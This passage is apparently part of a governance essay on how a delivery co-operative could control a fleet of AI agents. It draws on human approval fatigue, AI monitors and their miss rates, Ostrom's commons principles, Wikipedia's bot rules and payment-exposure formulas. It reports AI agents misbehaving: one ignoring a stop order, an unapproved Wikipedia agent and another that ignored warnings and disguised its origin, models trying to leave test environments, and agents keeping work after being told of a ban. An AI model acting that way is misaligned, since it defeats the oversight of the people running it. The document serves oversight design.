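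Evidence can also be deleted before anyone discovers an incident. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga says organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Mavračić's example bank also keeps its logs for 90 days. With that limit, Australian officials would have had a week left to examine their logs when OpenAI's email arrived, and logs from the January incident would have been gone for months. The co-operative should keep its payment logs for at least a year.

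### One dangerous command among many

Clause 7 avoids these delays by having two members check a large payment before it happens, but this helps only if they check it carefully. Anthropic tested how well people check such requests in Claude Code, which traditionally asked its user for permission before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results and explains why a second model now does most of this checking.

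A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused Claude Code's requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permissions.

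People stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

People also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as they handled more requests, falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, whereas auto mode's rate stayed the same. If the co-operative's members had to approve every irreversible action, they would get their fiftieth request in just over four minutes.

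If each member independently caught 13.6 per cent of bad payments, requiring two approvals would stop only about 25 per cent of them. The figure would be lower if the second member tended to trust the first.

These numbers may not carry over to invoices. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so members guarding their own money might be more careful. The drop to 5 per cent may partly reflect differences between the testers who reached 50 requests and those who did not. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the results supported a decision it wanted to make. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode would have refused in the experiment, which matters because a checker that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

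Weaker evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and 62 per cent of users have at some point turned requests off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Anthropic also had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

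Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to click "approve" too often stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 3 per cent of Claude's requests to run a single command, but 39 per cent of its plans for a whole piece of work. Some of the difference has other causes, since most single commands are harmless and a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way. But a plan is also easier to judge, because people can consider questions such as whether the job is worth doing, while a single command may mean little without the steps around it.

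This suggests that the co-operative's members should spend their time on what the agents are trying to do and leave routine checks to software. Two members could approve a list of the coming week's payments, showing each payee and amount. The enforcement point would release only the payments on the list, and members would review any others individually. Approving a list without this enforcement would be worse than the present arrangement, because nothing would stop an agent from departing from the list.

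Lowering the limit in Clause 7 from 500 euros to 300 would also give the same two people more payments to review, so each payment might get less attention. Members could measure how closely payments are checked by occasionally adding a fake invoice to the queue and counting how often someone catches it.

### From an alert to a decision

The Australian documents also show how long an organisation can take to act on a clear warning. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2:42 am on Thursday 10 September. The agency's security team saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of an inbox for reports from the public. Staff began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. Managers then discussed what taking the portal offline would disrupt, and had it offline by 6 pm that day.

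Noticing the email took a day and a half, and understanding it took about four days, including a weekend. Deciding and giving the order took less than a day. The agency rated the incident as low impact and had no evidence that the agent still had access, so its staff might have moved faster in an emergency. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the minister responsible conceded that the inbox attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it only once a day. The co-operative's charter could give outsiders an address for urgent warnings and name the member whose turn it is to read them.

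Four days is far too long when an agent is still acting. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can show that the alert is false. In most organisations, by contrast, the person who wants to stop the work has to justify stopping it. OpenAI's rule also stops some harmless work.

The staff's 30 minutes start when an alert is issued, which is later than the rule's name suggests. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something of concern, so a run could continue for an hour after detection even if everyone meets the target. The monitoring covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol use tools, and any use of tools by the newer Astra. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

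A deadline can force a decision without making the situation easier to understand. OpenAI's monitoring examines the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that such reasoning does not always accurately describe a model's goals.

People who can stop an agent must still decide when to do so. In OpenAI's run of 20 September, most of the two and a half hours passed after a person had begun reviewing the alert. Giving the order to stop is usually quick, although Summer Yue's case shows that an agent may not obey it.

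Clause 8(b) gives members only ten minutes, so they will often have to stop the agents before they know what is wrong. Many of those stops will probably turn out to be unnecessary. The charter should say that nobody will blame a member for a false alarm. Otherwise, the next person may wait to be certain.

### Letting a machine press the brake

Participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. The news site MeriTalk reported that more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part. The warning is a judgement from experience, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the delays above. NIST plans to revise its incident response guidance but has set no deadlines.

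An automated monitor can act in the time a person would need to open the alert. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects when a model tries to leave a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor can also run through the night without its performance declining, as auto mode's steady results in the experiment suggest.

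Other monitors leave the final decision to a person. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It can pause the session and prompt the user to review it, and the user can resume the work if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where a model had misbehaved, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less.

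Even a low rate of false alarms is a serious problem for a busy fleet. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Suppose the co-operative had a monitor with these error rates and one in 1,000 of its fleet's actions was harmful. Each hour, the monitor would catch about 12 harmful actions, miss two and raise about 58 false alarms. Roughly five alarms in six would be false, and the members reviewing them would soon be clicking through them by habit again.

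Auto mode reduces this burden by sending most refusals back to the agent, which can look for a safer way to do the job or ask the user. It returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the co-operative's monitor checked only irreversible actions, it would raise about three false alarms an hour.

Misses are harder to deal with because nobody knows about them at the time. Apollo Research, which tests AI safety, tried artificial attacks on auto mode to find its weaknesses. Auto mode missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic also checked how its monitors would have handled its first three incidents. Auto mode would have blocked two of them. Monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one, but new monitors that block actions live caught such behaviour reliably. Anthropic still advises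 people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Large payments should therefore still need members' approval, even if software checks them first.

A monitor also makes the members depend on one more machine. They have to decide whether the enforcement point should fail closed when the monitor breaks down. If the same company trained the monitor and the agents, both may make the same mistake. A monitor can also detect a problem but rate its severity too low, as OpenAI's did with some incidents in September. Like the model that reviews invoices, the monitor should be able to stop actions but never release them. The fake invoices used to test the members can also test the monitor, and the members can then compare how many they and the monitor caught.

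## What commons, co-operatives and communities that run bots show

A monitor can stop an agent at night, but people still have to decide who may restart the agent and who may change the monitor's rules. Villages that share a forest or an irrigation canal have dealt with similar questions for generations, as have Wikipedia's volunteers, who run bots that edit articles automatically, for about two decades.

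### Ostrom's eight principles

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had managed such resources themselves for a long time, and derives eight design principles from what those communities had in common. Many scholars had assumed that users would ruin such a resource unless a government or a private owner took charge.

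Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 77 cases from later research. They split three of the principles into two parts each, then recorded whether each condition was present in each case and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. A case supports a principle if the condition accompanies success, or if its absence accompanies failure. The table gives the number of supporting cases per contrary case and suggests how a charter for agents could apply the same idea.

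| Principle | Supporting cases per contrary case | Possible clause in the co-operative's charter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users and the resource | 5.3 for users, 2.2 for the resource | A register of members, agents and the accounts that agents may use |
| 2. Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions | 5.0 for fit, 10.0 for proportion | Limits based on the fleet's own work, and more reviewing duty for teams that run more agents |
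| 3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them | 2.8 | Clause 7(e), amendment by a general meeting |
| 4. Monitoring, by people who answer to the users | 3.8 for monitoring, 11.7 for accountability | A log that every member can read, and reviewers whom the members elect |
| 5. Sanctions that start small and increase | 2.3 | A lower payment limit after one breach, suspension after a second |
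| 6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | 3.2 | A panel that hears appeals from members, couriers and suppliers |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | 2.2 | A list of the laws and developers' rules that override the charter |
| 8. Small units of government inside larger ones | 2.0 | Team rules within the fleet's rules, and agreements with other fleets |

The strongest result is that 27 of the 28 communities whose monitors were users or answered to users succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 whose monitors were neither users nor accountable to them. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal with hired guards. In Jylachitti, the households that used the forest paid and supervised the guards. In Dhulkhel, local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were starting to take too much timber by the end of the study. If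 the co-operative let the company that sells it agents also run the monitor and choose its settings, members would, like the users in Dhulkhel, depend on monitoring they do not supervise.

### What the case studies can prove

The principles and success tend to occur together in these figures, but this doesn't show that adopting a principle will make a community succeed. A study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers tend to hire guards once a forest is in trouble. Something else may also explain both the rules and the success. Some critics argue that members' dependence on one another matters most, and that it makes good rules easier to establish.

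Many cases also lacked information on several principles, so each ratio in the table comes from a different set of 22 to 63 cases. Researchers who know the principles might be inclined to find them, although studies that set out to test the principles found no more support for them than studies that never mentioned them.

*Explaining success and failure in the commons* (Baggio, Barnett and colleagues, 2016) re-examined 69 of the cases with a stricter definition of success, which ruled out communities with serious conflict or distrust. Successful communities met an average of 8.7 of the same 11 parts of the principles, and unsuccessful ones met 4.3. Success depended on combinations of principles, so whether a community met any single one was a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Rules that fit local conditions and benefits in proportion to contributions mattered everywhere. Clear limits on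 membership mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, and monitoring mattered more for those that stay in place, such as trees. The study reused the same cases, so it was not an independent test. The two teams also sometimes classified a case differently.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the principles describe probabilities, and leave open whether they work for large systems. *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* argues that the principles apply well beyond natural resources, but none of the cases in the two reviews involved software. The co-operative can best use the principles as a checklist for finding likely weaknesses. For instance, a charter with no way to appeal probably needs one, but adding it won't make the fleet safe.

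### Where the comparison breaks down

A village can count its fishers and reduce their number by excluding one, but when a co-operative excludes an agent, someone can start an identical copy a second later. The boundary therefore has to apply to something that copying doesn't multiply, such as the original grant in Zhu and Wang's ledger or the person responsible for the agent. Copying is also a good reason not to give agents votes, because whoever could start the most agents would win.

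Small penalties work on people partly because neighbours find out. An agent feels no shame, and a penalty doesn't change its behaviour unless someone retrains the model or puts a record of the penalty in its context. Even that may not work. When Yang and colleagues told coding agents that they had ignored a ban, most of the agents still did not withdraw their work. A penalty on an agent is useful if it reduces what the agent can do, for instance by cutting its payment limit from 500 euros to 100. A penalty meant to change behaviour has to apply to the person who runs the agent. Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues advise groups that share data to consider intent and harm when they set a penalty (*A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom's Principles to Data Commons Governance*, 2021), and with an agent the relevant intent is its operator's.

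Monitoring and appeals can come too late when agents act quickly. In a Peruvian irrigation system that Cox and colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water and monitoring takes almost no effort. Software can make monitoring easy too, but a fleet of agents that acts in milliseconds can empty an account before anyone reads the log. The co-operative therefore has to apply its most important checks at the enforcement point, before an agent acts. An appeal panel can still help a courier whom an agent has wrongly removed from the list, but it can't recover a payment to a thief.

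It is also less obvious what a fleet uses up. *Governing a codebase as a commons*, by the software developer b-erdem, examines this in three projects whose code AI agents largely write. These projects can run out of reviewers' time, coherence in the design and people's trust in the result. The code itself is not a common-pool resource by Ostrom's definition, because copying it leaves no less for anyone else. The co-operative can run out of members' attention as well as money. If one team's agents send 50 doubtful payments a day for approval, members have less time for everyone else's. This is why the suggestion in the table is for teams with more agents to do more of the reviewing. b-erdem warns that such a rule fails in large public projects, where people can contribute a change and leave others to maintain it.

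### Simulated agents under Ostrom's rules

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) wrote the first six principles as formal rules and tested them on simulated agents, which were simple programs without an AI model. Of the 120 agents, 100 were members who could draw on a shared pool and 20 were outsiders who could only steal from it. The pool refilled at a rate that changed every 50 steps, and each simulation ended after 500 steps, or earlier if the pool or the membership ran out. They ran the simulation 100 times for each set of rules.

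When all the members were honest but half the outsiders stole, pools with a guarded boundary but no method for sharing the resource all ran out after about 140 steps. With strict guarding and allocation rules, about a fifth of the pools lasted at least twice as long. When members could also vote on the allocation method, every pool lasted to the end.

That result's apparent support for collective rule-making depends on how the simulation worked. Members voted on the method at every step. When an outside authority chose it instead, the authority used the same procedure but reconsidered the method only every 50 steps. The members did better because they adapted faster. Voting in the simulation was also instant and free, unlike a general meeting.

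The researchers then made half the members willing to take too much and added occasional honest mistakes. They measured how much of the resource the agents obtained for their own use over the whole simulation:

| Rules in force | Thousands of units obtained |
|---|---|
| Boundaries, allocation rules and voting | 765 |
| The same, plus monitoring and expulsion for a first offence | 1,000 |
| The same, but with penalties that increase | 1,537 |
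| The same, plus appeals | 1,581 |
| Theoretical maximum | 2,002 |

Expulsion for a first offence kept most pools from running out but removed many honest members who had made mistakes. Penalties that increased with each offence kept far more of these members, and no pool ran out. Allowing appeals kept even more, but a few pools ran out because some deliberate offenders won their appeals. The benefit of mild penalties depends on the assumption that the programs could become more compliant after serving a penalty, which may not be true of AI agents.

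Monitoring could also do harm. Each check on a member used 50 units, and the stricter setting checked 10 per cent of members at every step. When half the members took too much, strict monitoring more than doubled what the agents obtained, from 606,000 units to 1,306,000. When every member was honest, the same monitoring emptied every pool before step 150 and reduced the total from 1,987,000 units to 405,000. Pitt and colleagues conclude that no single setting suits all conditions. Monitoring takes up the co-operative members' attention, so the co-operative should be able to increase or reduce checks as the rate of bad payments changes.

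### Who takes part

Unlike the simulated members, real members of co-operatives often don't vote. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American research and advocacy group, reported in 2016 that more than 70 per cent of US rural electric co-operatives had turnouts below 10 per cent in board elections. Couriers may care more about the software that assigns their work than electricity co-operative members care about their supplier's rules. But Clause 7(e) requires only two-thirds of the votes cast, so if the delivery co-operative had 200 members and 16 came to a meeting, 11 could raise the payment limit.

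Communities can also become less open as they grow. In 2014, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill used data from 683 wikis, websites that their users write together, to test the "iron law of oligarchy", the theory that a small leadership comes to dominate democratic organisations as they grow. As wikis gained contributors, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and existing administrators reversed more of the work of experienced contributors. This suggests that a community can let anyone contribute and still be slow to admit new leaders, though it doesn't prove that administrators wanted to exclude anyone.

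A vote is not enough if nobody carries out the decision. Schneider says members' decisions at Social.coop were carried out slowly or not at all partly because of the group's structure. Its technical workers are volunteers with small stipends, and it has no chief executive who could hire or dismiss them. Cox and colleagues mention a more severe case in Tanzania, where villagers belonged to an assembly that was supposed to manage their grazing land but could not make effective decisions.

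The co-operative's programmers would have similar power, because a vote to lower the limit has no effect until someone changes the policy file. The charter could require the change within 24 hours and let any member named in Schedule A suspend the affected payments if the programmers miss the deadline. A public record of when each vote closed and when the new rule reached every enforcement point would expose delays. The members should also elect the people in Schedule A for fixed terms, so that the power to stop and restart the fleet doesn't stay with its founders.

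### Wikipedia's bots

The closest precedent for a charter of this kind is how English-language Wikipedia governs bots, programs that edit its pages automatically. Under the May 2024 version of its bot policy, each bot needs its own account, which must identify the person who runs it, and that person is responsible for repairing any damage. The Bot Approvals Group, technically experienced volunteers approved by the community, considers each proposed task in public. It usually asks for a short, supervised trial before approving a bot, and the approval covers only the proposed task.

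The policy divides power over bots among several groups:

| Power | Who holds it on Wikipedia | Who could hold it in the co-operative |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a bot that breaks the rules | Any administrator | Any one member named in Schedule A |
| Approve a task or withdraw approval | The Bot Approvals Group, after public discussion | An elected panel |
| Change the policy | The wider community | A general meeting |
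| Deal with an operator's conduct | The community's ordinary dispute procedures | The co-operative's disciplinary procedure |

The 2024 policy encourages operators to provide a stop button, but imposes no general duty to stop a bot on request. It asks people to try the button first if a bot is causing serious problems. If there is no button or the matter is urgent, they can ask an administrator to block the account. A block takes effect on Wikipedia's servers, so it works even if the operator is asleep or the bot doesn't respond to its stop button. The standard is stricter for bots with administrators' powers, which operators should shut down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour.

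A bot can also lose its permission without malfunctioning. If neither the bot nor its operator has been active for two years, the bot loses its approval after a week's notice. Only an administrator may run a bot with administrators' powers, and if the operator loses those powers, the bot normally loses them at the same time. The co-operative could cancel an agent's payment permission when the member responsible for it leaves.

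By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval. Most bots should also work slowly enough for people to review their edits. Each of the co-operative's agents takes only 4 actions a minute, but the fleet takes 240, so limiting each agent would not keep the work slow enough to review. The members would need to limit the whole fleet based on how much they can check.

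ClueBot NG, which finds and reverses vandalism, shows how a community can control an automatic monitor. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, any administrator can turn the bot off by changing one page to "False". People also set the maximum share of good edits it may mistake for vandalism. At an earlier limit of 0.25 per cent, the bot caught about 55 per cent of vandalism, and at 0.1 per cent it caught about 40 per cent. Because the limit is published, anyone who thinks the bot is too strict or too lenient can argue for a different one. If the bot reverses a good edit, the editor can restore it and report the mistake, which is the kind of quick, easy remedy Ostrom recommended. The co-operative could publish a similar limit for its payment monitor.

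In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG stopped working four times, for days or weeks. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these failures to find out how much Wikipedia relied on the bot. People and other tools eventually reversed the edits it would have caught, but the time taken to reverse bad edits almost doubled. This delay was tolerable because Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page, and restoring one a day late still repairs the page, although some readers will have seen the vandalism. If the co-operative's monitor failed for a day, however, members could review all the payments afterwards and still not recover the money, so they would need to slow or stop irreversible actions while the monitor was down.

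### AI agents on Wikipedia

In March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began writing and editing Wikipedia articles, mainly about AI safety and forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that volunteers who review new articles flagged its work on 6 March. The account then disclosed that it was an AI agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. Gizmodo, citing the agent's blog, reports that the agent's operator had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made changes without a person's approval. Nobody had applied for permission to run it as a bot.

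One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. Another editor blocked the account. Some days later, the agent answered a question on its own discussion page, which blocked users can normally still edit. An editor posted the same string again, but it had no effect. That editor later found evidence in the agent's public code that its operator had changed the program in the meantime. The agent went on to post a complaint about the editors' conduct, and Wikipedia then removed its access to the discussion page.

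The string worked only as long as the operator left the agent open to it. The block did not need the operator's co-operation, but it covered only Wikipedia, and the agent continued to post about the dispute on a blog and on a social network for AI agents. The first block also left one page open to the agent. The co-operative's members would face the same problem if they cut an agent off from the bank and forgot that it could still email suppliers.

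Wikipedia's older rules did not fit TomWikiAssist well. They require approval for automated editing, but in practice they focus on bots that edit quickly or in large numbers. The Wikipedian points out that TomWikiAssist worked at about the pace of a person, and that an agent that didn't disclose what it was would be harder to catch. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections that disguised its origin. Wikipedia blocked that account too.

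On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline that bars people from using language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions such as limited help with their own prose. The earlier guideline covered only writing new articles from scratch (Reporters' Lab, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the change, was concerned about agents that can work around the clock. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales has since said that agents might usefully alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, but that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly (AFP, *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

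A written rule doesn't reveal an undisclosed agent. Wikipedia has to let strangers edit, so it must often infer from an account's writing or behaviour that a machine is using it. The co-operative's task is easier because it can issue every credential itself and refuse any program that lacks one.

### A slow repair and a fast theft

Some organisations run on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single party controls. Their members vote on changes, and software carries out the approved ones automatically. Members usually vote with digital tokens, and those with more tokens get more votes. Two failures illustrate the risks of voting too slowly or too quickly.

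Compound is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2021, every change to its program took about seven days: two for review, three for voting and two more before it took effect. This gave users time to examine a proposal and withdraw their money if they disliked it. At the end of September, Proposal 62 changed how Compound rewarded its users with tokens. The new code used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", which let some users claim far more than they had earned. About 280,000 tokens, worth more than 80 million dollars, were at risk.

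Compound's members could not repair the fault without another vote, and people claimed tokens while they waited. On 3 October, someone used a function open to anyone to move about 202,000 more tokens from a reserve into the faulty program. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, asked people to return what they had received, and some did. Proposal 62 had gone through the same process, and the review period had not prevented the error.

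Compound had an emergency control called the pause guardian. The guardian could suspend functions such as new borrowing, but only a vote of token holders could resume them. It could not suspend the payment of rewards.

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, had a faster procedure: a proposal with two-thirds of the votes could take effect after 24 hours. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would hand over Beanstalk's assets, along with another to donate 250,000 dollars to Ukraine. The next day, the attacker took out flash loans of about a billion dollars. A flash loan needs no security because the borrower takes and repays the money within a single transaction. The attacker deposited the borrowed money to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loans. Beanstalk lost about 182 million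 dollars, of which the attacker kept less than half.

The 24-hour wait gave members a chance to object, but nobody stopped the proposal. Beanstalk also counted votes the attacker had held for only a moment. Compound recorded each person's votes when voting began, so tokens borrowed later would not have counted. The delivery co-operative gives each member one vote, so nobody can buy votes with a loan. But someone could still recruit 50 new members the day before a meeting.

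### Pausing and amending

A seven-day wait would have given Beanstalk's members more time to discover the theft, and an emergency vote might have saved much of Compound's money. No single waiting time would have suited both, because Compound needed to stop payments already under way and Beanstalk needed to prevent a new one. A change that reduces what software may do can usually take effect quickly, because a mistake mainly interrupts work, but people need time to examine a change that gives software more power.

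Compound and Wikipedia both give a few people the power to stop something quickly and leave changes to the rules to a larger group. Clauses 7(d) and 8 already let one named member of the co-operative suspend payments or stop the fleet. A further clause, again with invented figures, could separate this power from the power to amend:

> 10. Pausing and amending. (a) A pause may only reduce what agents may do. It may not move money, add an agent or change a rule. (b) A pause longer than 14 days needs the approval of a general meeting. If the meeting refuses, two named members restart the agents under Clause 8(c). (c) An amendment that narrows what agents may do takes effect at once. Any other amendment takes effect after seven days. (d) Only people who were members when notice of the meeting went out may vote. No agent may vote or act for a member. (e) An amendment to this clause or to Clause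 7(e) requires two-thirds of the votes cast, with at least a quarter of the members present.

Under paragraph (a), a thief with a named member's key could stop deliveries, which might be serious, but could not take the money as Beanstalk's attacker did. The 14-day limit in (b) prevents a few people from using a permanent pause to repeal a rule the members want. The agents do not restart automatically when the time is up, because the original danger might still be there.

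Paragraph (c) requires someone to judge whether an amendment narrows or widens the agents' powers. Lowering the payment limit clearly narrows them. Replacing a payment limit of 500 euros with a daily limit of 1,000 euros narrows them in one way and widens them in another, so the members would have to wait seven days. If part of the change was urgent, they could vote on it separately.

Paragraph (e) addresses the "paradox of self-amendment", which Pitt and Mertzani (2024) discuss in *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*. They cite the philosopher Peter Suber's argument that a system of rules that can change itself without restriction will end in contradiction. In practice, if a bare majority of the co-operative's members could amend Clause 10, they could abolish the seven-day wait at one meeting and give the agents access to the savings account at the next. The quorum in (e) makes this harder,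 but with turnouts like those of the electric co-operatives, it could also prevent members from ever correcting the clause. The co-operative could let absent members vote online, provided the vote does not run through the agents or their credentials.

A power to pause helps only if it covers the function that has gone wrong, and Compound's did not. The co-operative's pause controls, like its enforcement points, have to cover every route its agents can use, so members should check them again whenever an agent gets a new tool.

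## Can human revocation keep pace? The calculation

Even a pause control that covers every route has to take effect before the agents do serious damage. How much damage they can do depends on how fast the fleet works and how long people take to stop it.

### The exposure formula

Four delays separate the first wrong action from the last. People have to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the fleet and spread the order to every enforcement point, and then work already in progress has to drain away. For N agents that each take a actions a minute, with the delays in minutes, exposure is

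```
E = N × a × (t_notice + t_decide + t_spread + t_drain)
```

If i is the share of actions that nobody can reverse, the fleet can do lasting harm up to i × E times. The co-operative has N = 60, a = 4 and i = 0.05, which gives these results:

| Total delay | Actions | Irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 20 | 1 |
| 35 seconds | 140 | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 2,400 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 14,400 | 720 |
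| 2.5 hours | 36,000 | 1,800 |

To keep the average at one irreversible action or fewer, the whole chain must take no more than five seconds. If irreversible actions occur at random, there is still a 26 per cent chance of two or more in that time. To be 95 per cent sure of no more than one, the members would need to finish in 1.8 seconds, which is too little time for anyone to read an alert and make a decision.

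The formula assumes that every action is at risk, which usually overstates the harm. If a fault affects one action in 100, the 36,000 actions include 360 wrong ones, 18 of them irreversible. The formula also assumes a steady rate, which can understate the harm, because one event can set off many agents at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) analysed public test records in which agents with different tasks met the same planted instruction. On average, 84 per cent of the agents then produced the same outside effect.

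The 5 per cent share is invented, so it should be checked against data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared irreversible. With that share, the co-operative's members would have 31 seconds instead of five, and a delay of two and a half hours would allow 288 irreversible actions. But the co-operative's 5 per cent is a share of outside actions only. In Mohammadi's records, 22 per cent of tool calls had an outside effect, so 0.8 per cent of all calls would be about 3.6 per cent of the outside ones, although the 0.8 and 22 per cent figures come from different agents.

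### Which delay matters most

A faster switch shortens only t_spread. In OpenAI's run of 20 September, about 18 minutes passed before a person began reviewing the alert, and the run continued for another 132 minutes. At the co-operative's rate, the fleet would take 4,320 actions before the review began and 31,680 after. Making a 35-second switch instant would prevent 140 actions, or 0.4 per cent of the total.

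People can respond faster than that. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes an incident on 28 July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers by agents it was testing. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That was fast compared with the other incidents this year, but in an hour the co-operative's fleet could take 720 irreversible actions, not counting any it took before detection.

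The delay before detection is also hard to measure, because the first wrong action people find may not be the first that happened. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in was apparently "more long-term and widespread" than they had thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

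Detecting misuse can still be the slowest step when revocation is automatic. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) connected an alarm directly to revocation. The alarm went off when a program logged in to a decoy server or used a fake key, neither of which a legitimate program should need. In one test, the system refused the intruder's next request within 303 milliseconds of the login, long enough for the co-operative's fleet to take about one action. But in a trial with AI agents, the three it caught kept their access for 39 to 59 seconds after receiving the fake key, because the system had to wait for them to use it. In an earlier test, an agent ignored every decoy and used a real key that had leaked, so no alarm went off.

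### What changes the answer

The members can change the other parts of the formula too:

| Measure | What it changes | Effect in the co-operative | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions per minute | Six irreversible actions an hour would limit a ten-minute response to one | The fleet normally takes 720 an hour |
| Holding period | The time before an action becomes irreversible | With a three-hour hold, a response within 2.5 hours could cancel every one | About 2,160 actions wait at any time |
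| One-minute lease | Time to spread the order | At most 240 actions after the last renewal | The fleet stops if the renewal server fails |
| Automatic stop | Time to notice and decide | Seconds instead of minutes or hours, for faults it detects | False alarms |
| Cap | The number of actions, whatever the time | At most n irreversible actions per allowance | Legitimate work waits when the allowance runs out |

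A holding period works like a head start. If T is the total delay and h is the hold, both in minutes, the number of irreversible actions that escape is

```
i × N × a × max(0, T − h)
```

A one-hour hold would reduce the 1,800 irreversible actions in the 2.5-hour case to 1,080. A three-hour hold would reduce them to zero, provided the members can cancel the queued actions as well as stop the agents. Holding periods therefore help most when they are longer than the members' actual response time, which the members can measure in drills.

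A lease and a cap protect against different faults. At normal speed, one of the co-operative's agents takes four actions during a one-minute lease, so the lease is stricter than a cap of 50 uses. The cap matters when a fault makes an agent much faster. In Parakhin's simulations, slow agents took similar numbers of unauthorised actions under every method of revocation, between 15 and 35 on average, and the methods differed widely only with a fast agent. The cap adds modest overhead. An agent with 50 uses has to renew after every 50 actions, which adds a check to 2 per cent of them, and with ten uses the figure is 10 per cent.

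Parakhin's cap limits the number of actions but not how much damage each does. A single call deleted PocketOS's database, and an attacker who controls an agent could use all 50 actions to do as much harm as possible.

### Sharing a cap across the fleet

Limits on individual agents or suppliers also add up. A fault that paid 50 suppliers 2,000 euros each in a day would cost the co-operative 100,000 euros without breaking Clause 7.

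Mohammadi simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to 50,000 dollars, and their owner could tolerate 250,000 dollars of unrecoverable loss in a day. A price alert prompted them all to try to buy at once. With only individual limits, the fleet exceeded the owner's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. Mohammadi's alternative is a shared budget. Before releasing each order, software estimates how much money the owner could not recover and deducts it from the budget, or refuses the order if too little remains. None of the 300 runs exceeded the limit with this check.

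An automatic breaker that stopped the fleet once losses reached the limit did less well. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit with instant information and 2.2 times with a delay of 50 steps in a 1,000-step day, because the orders had already gone out by the time the breaker reacted.

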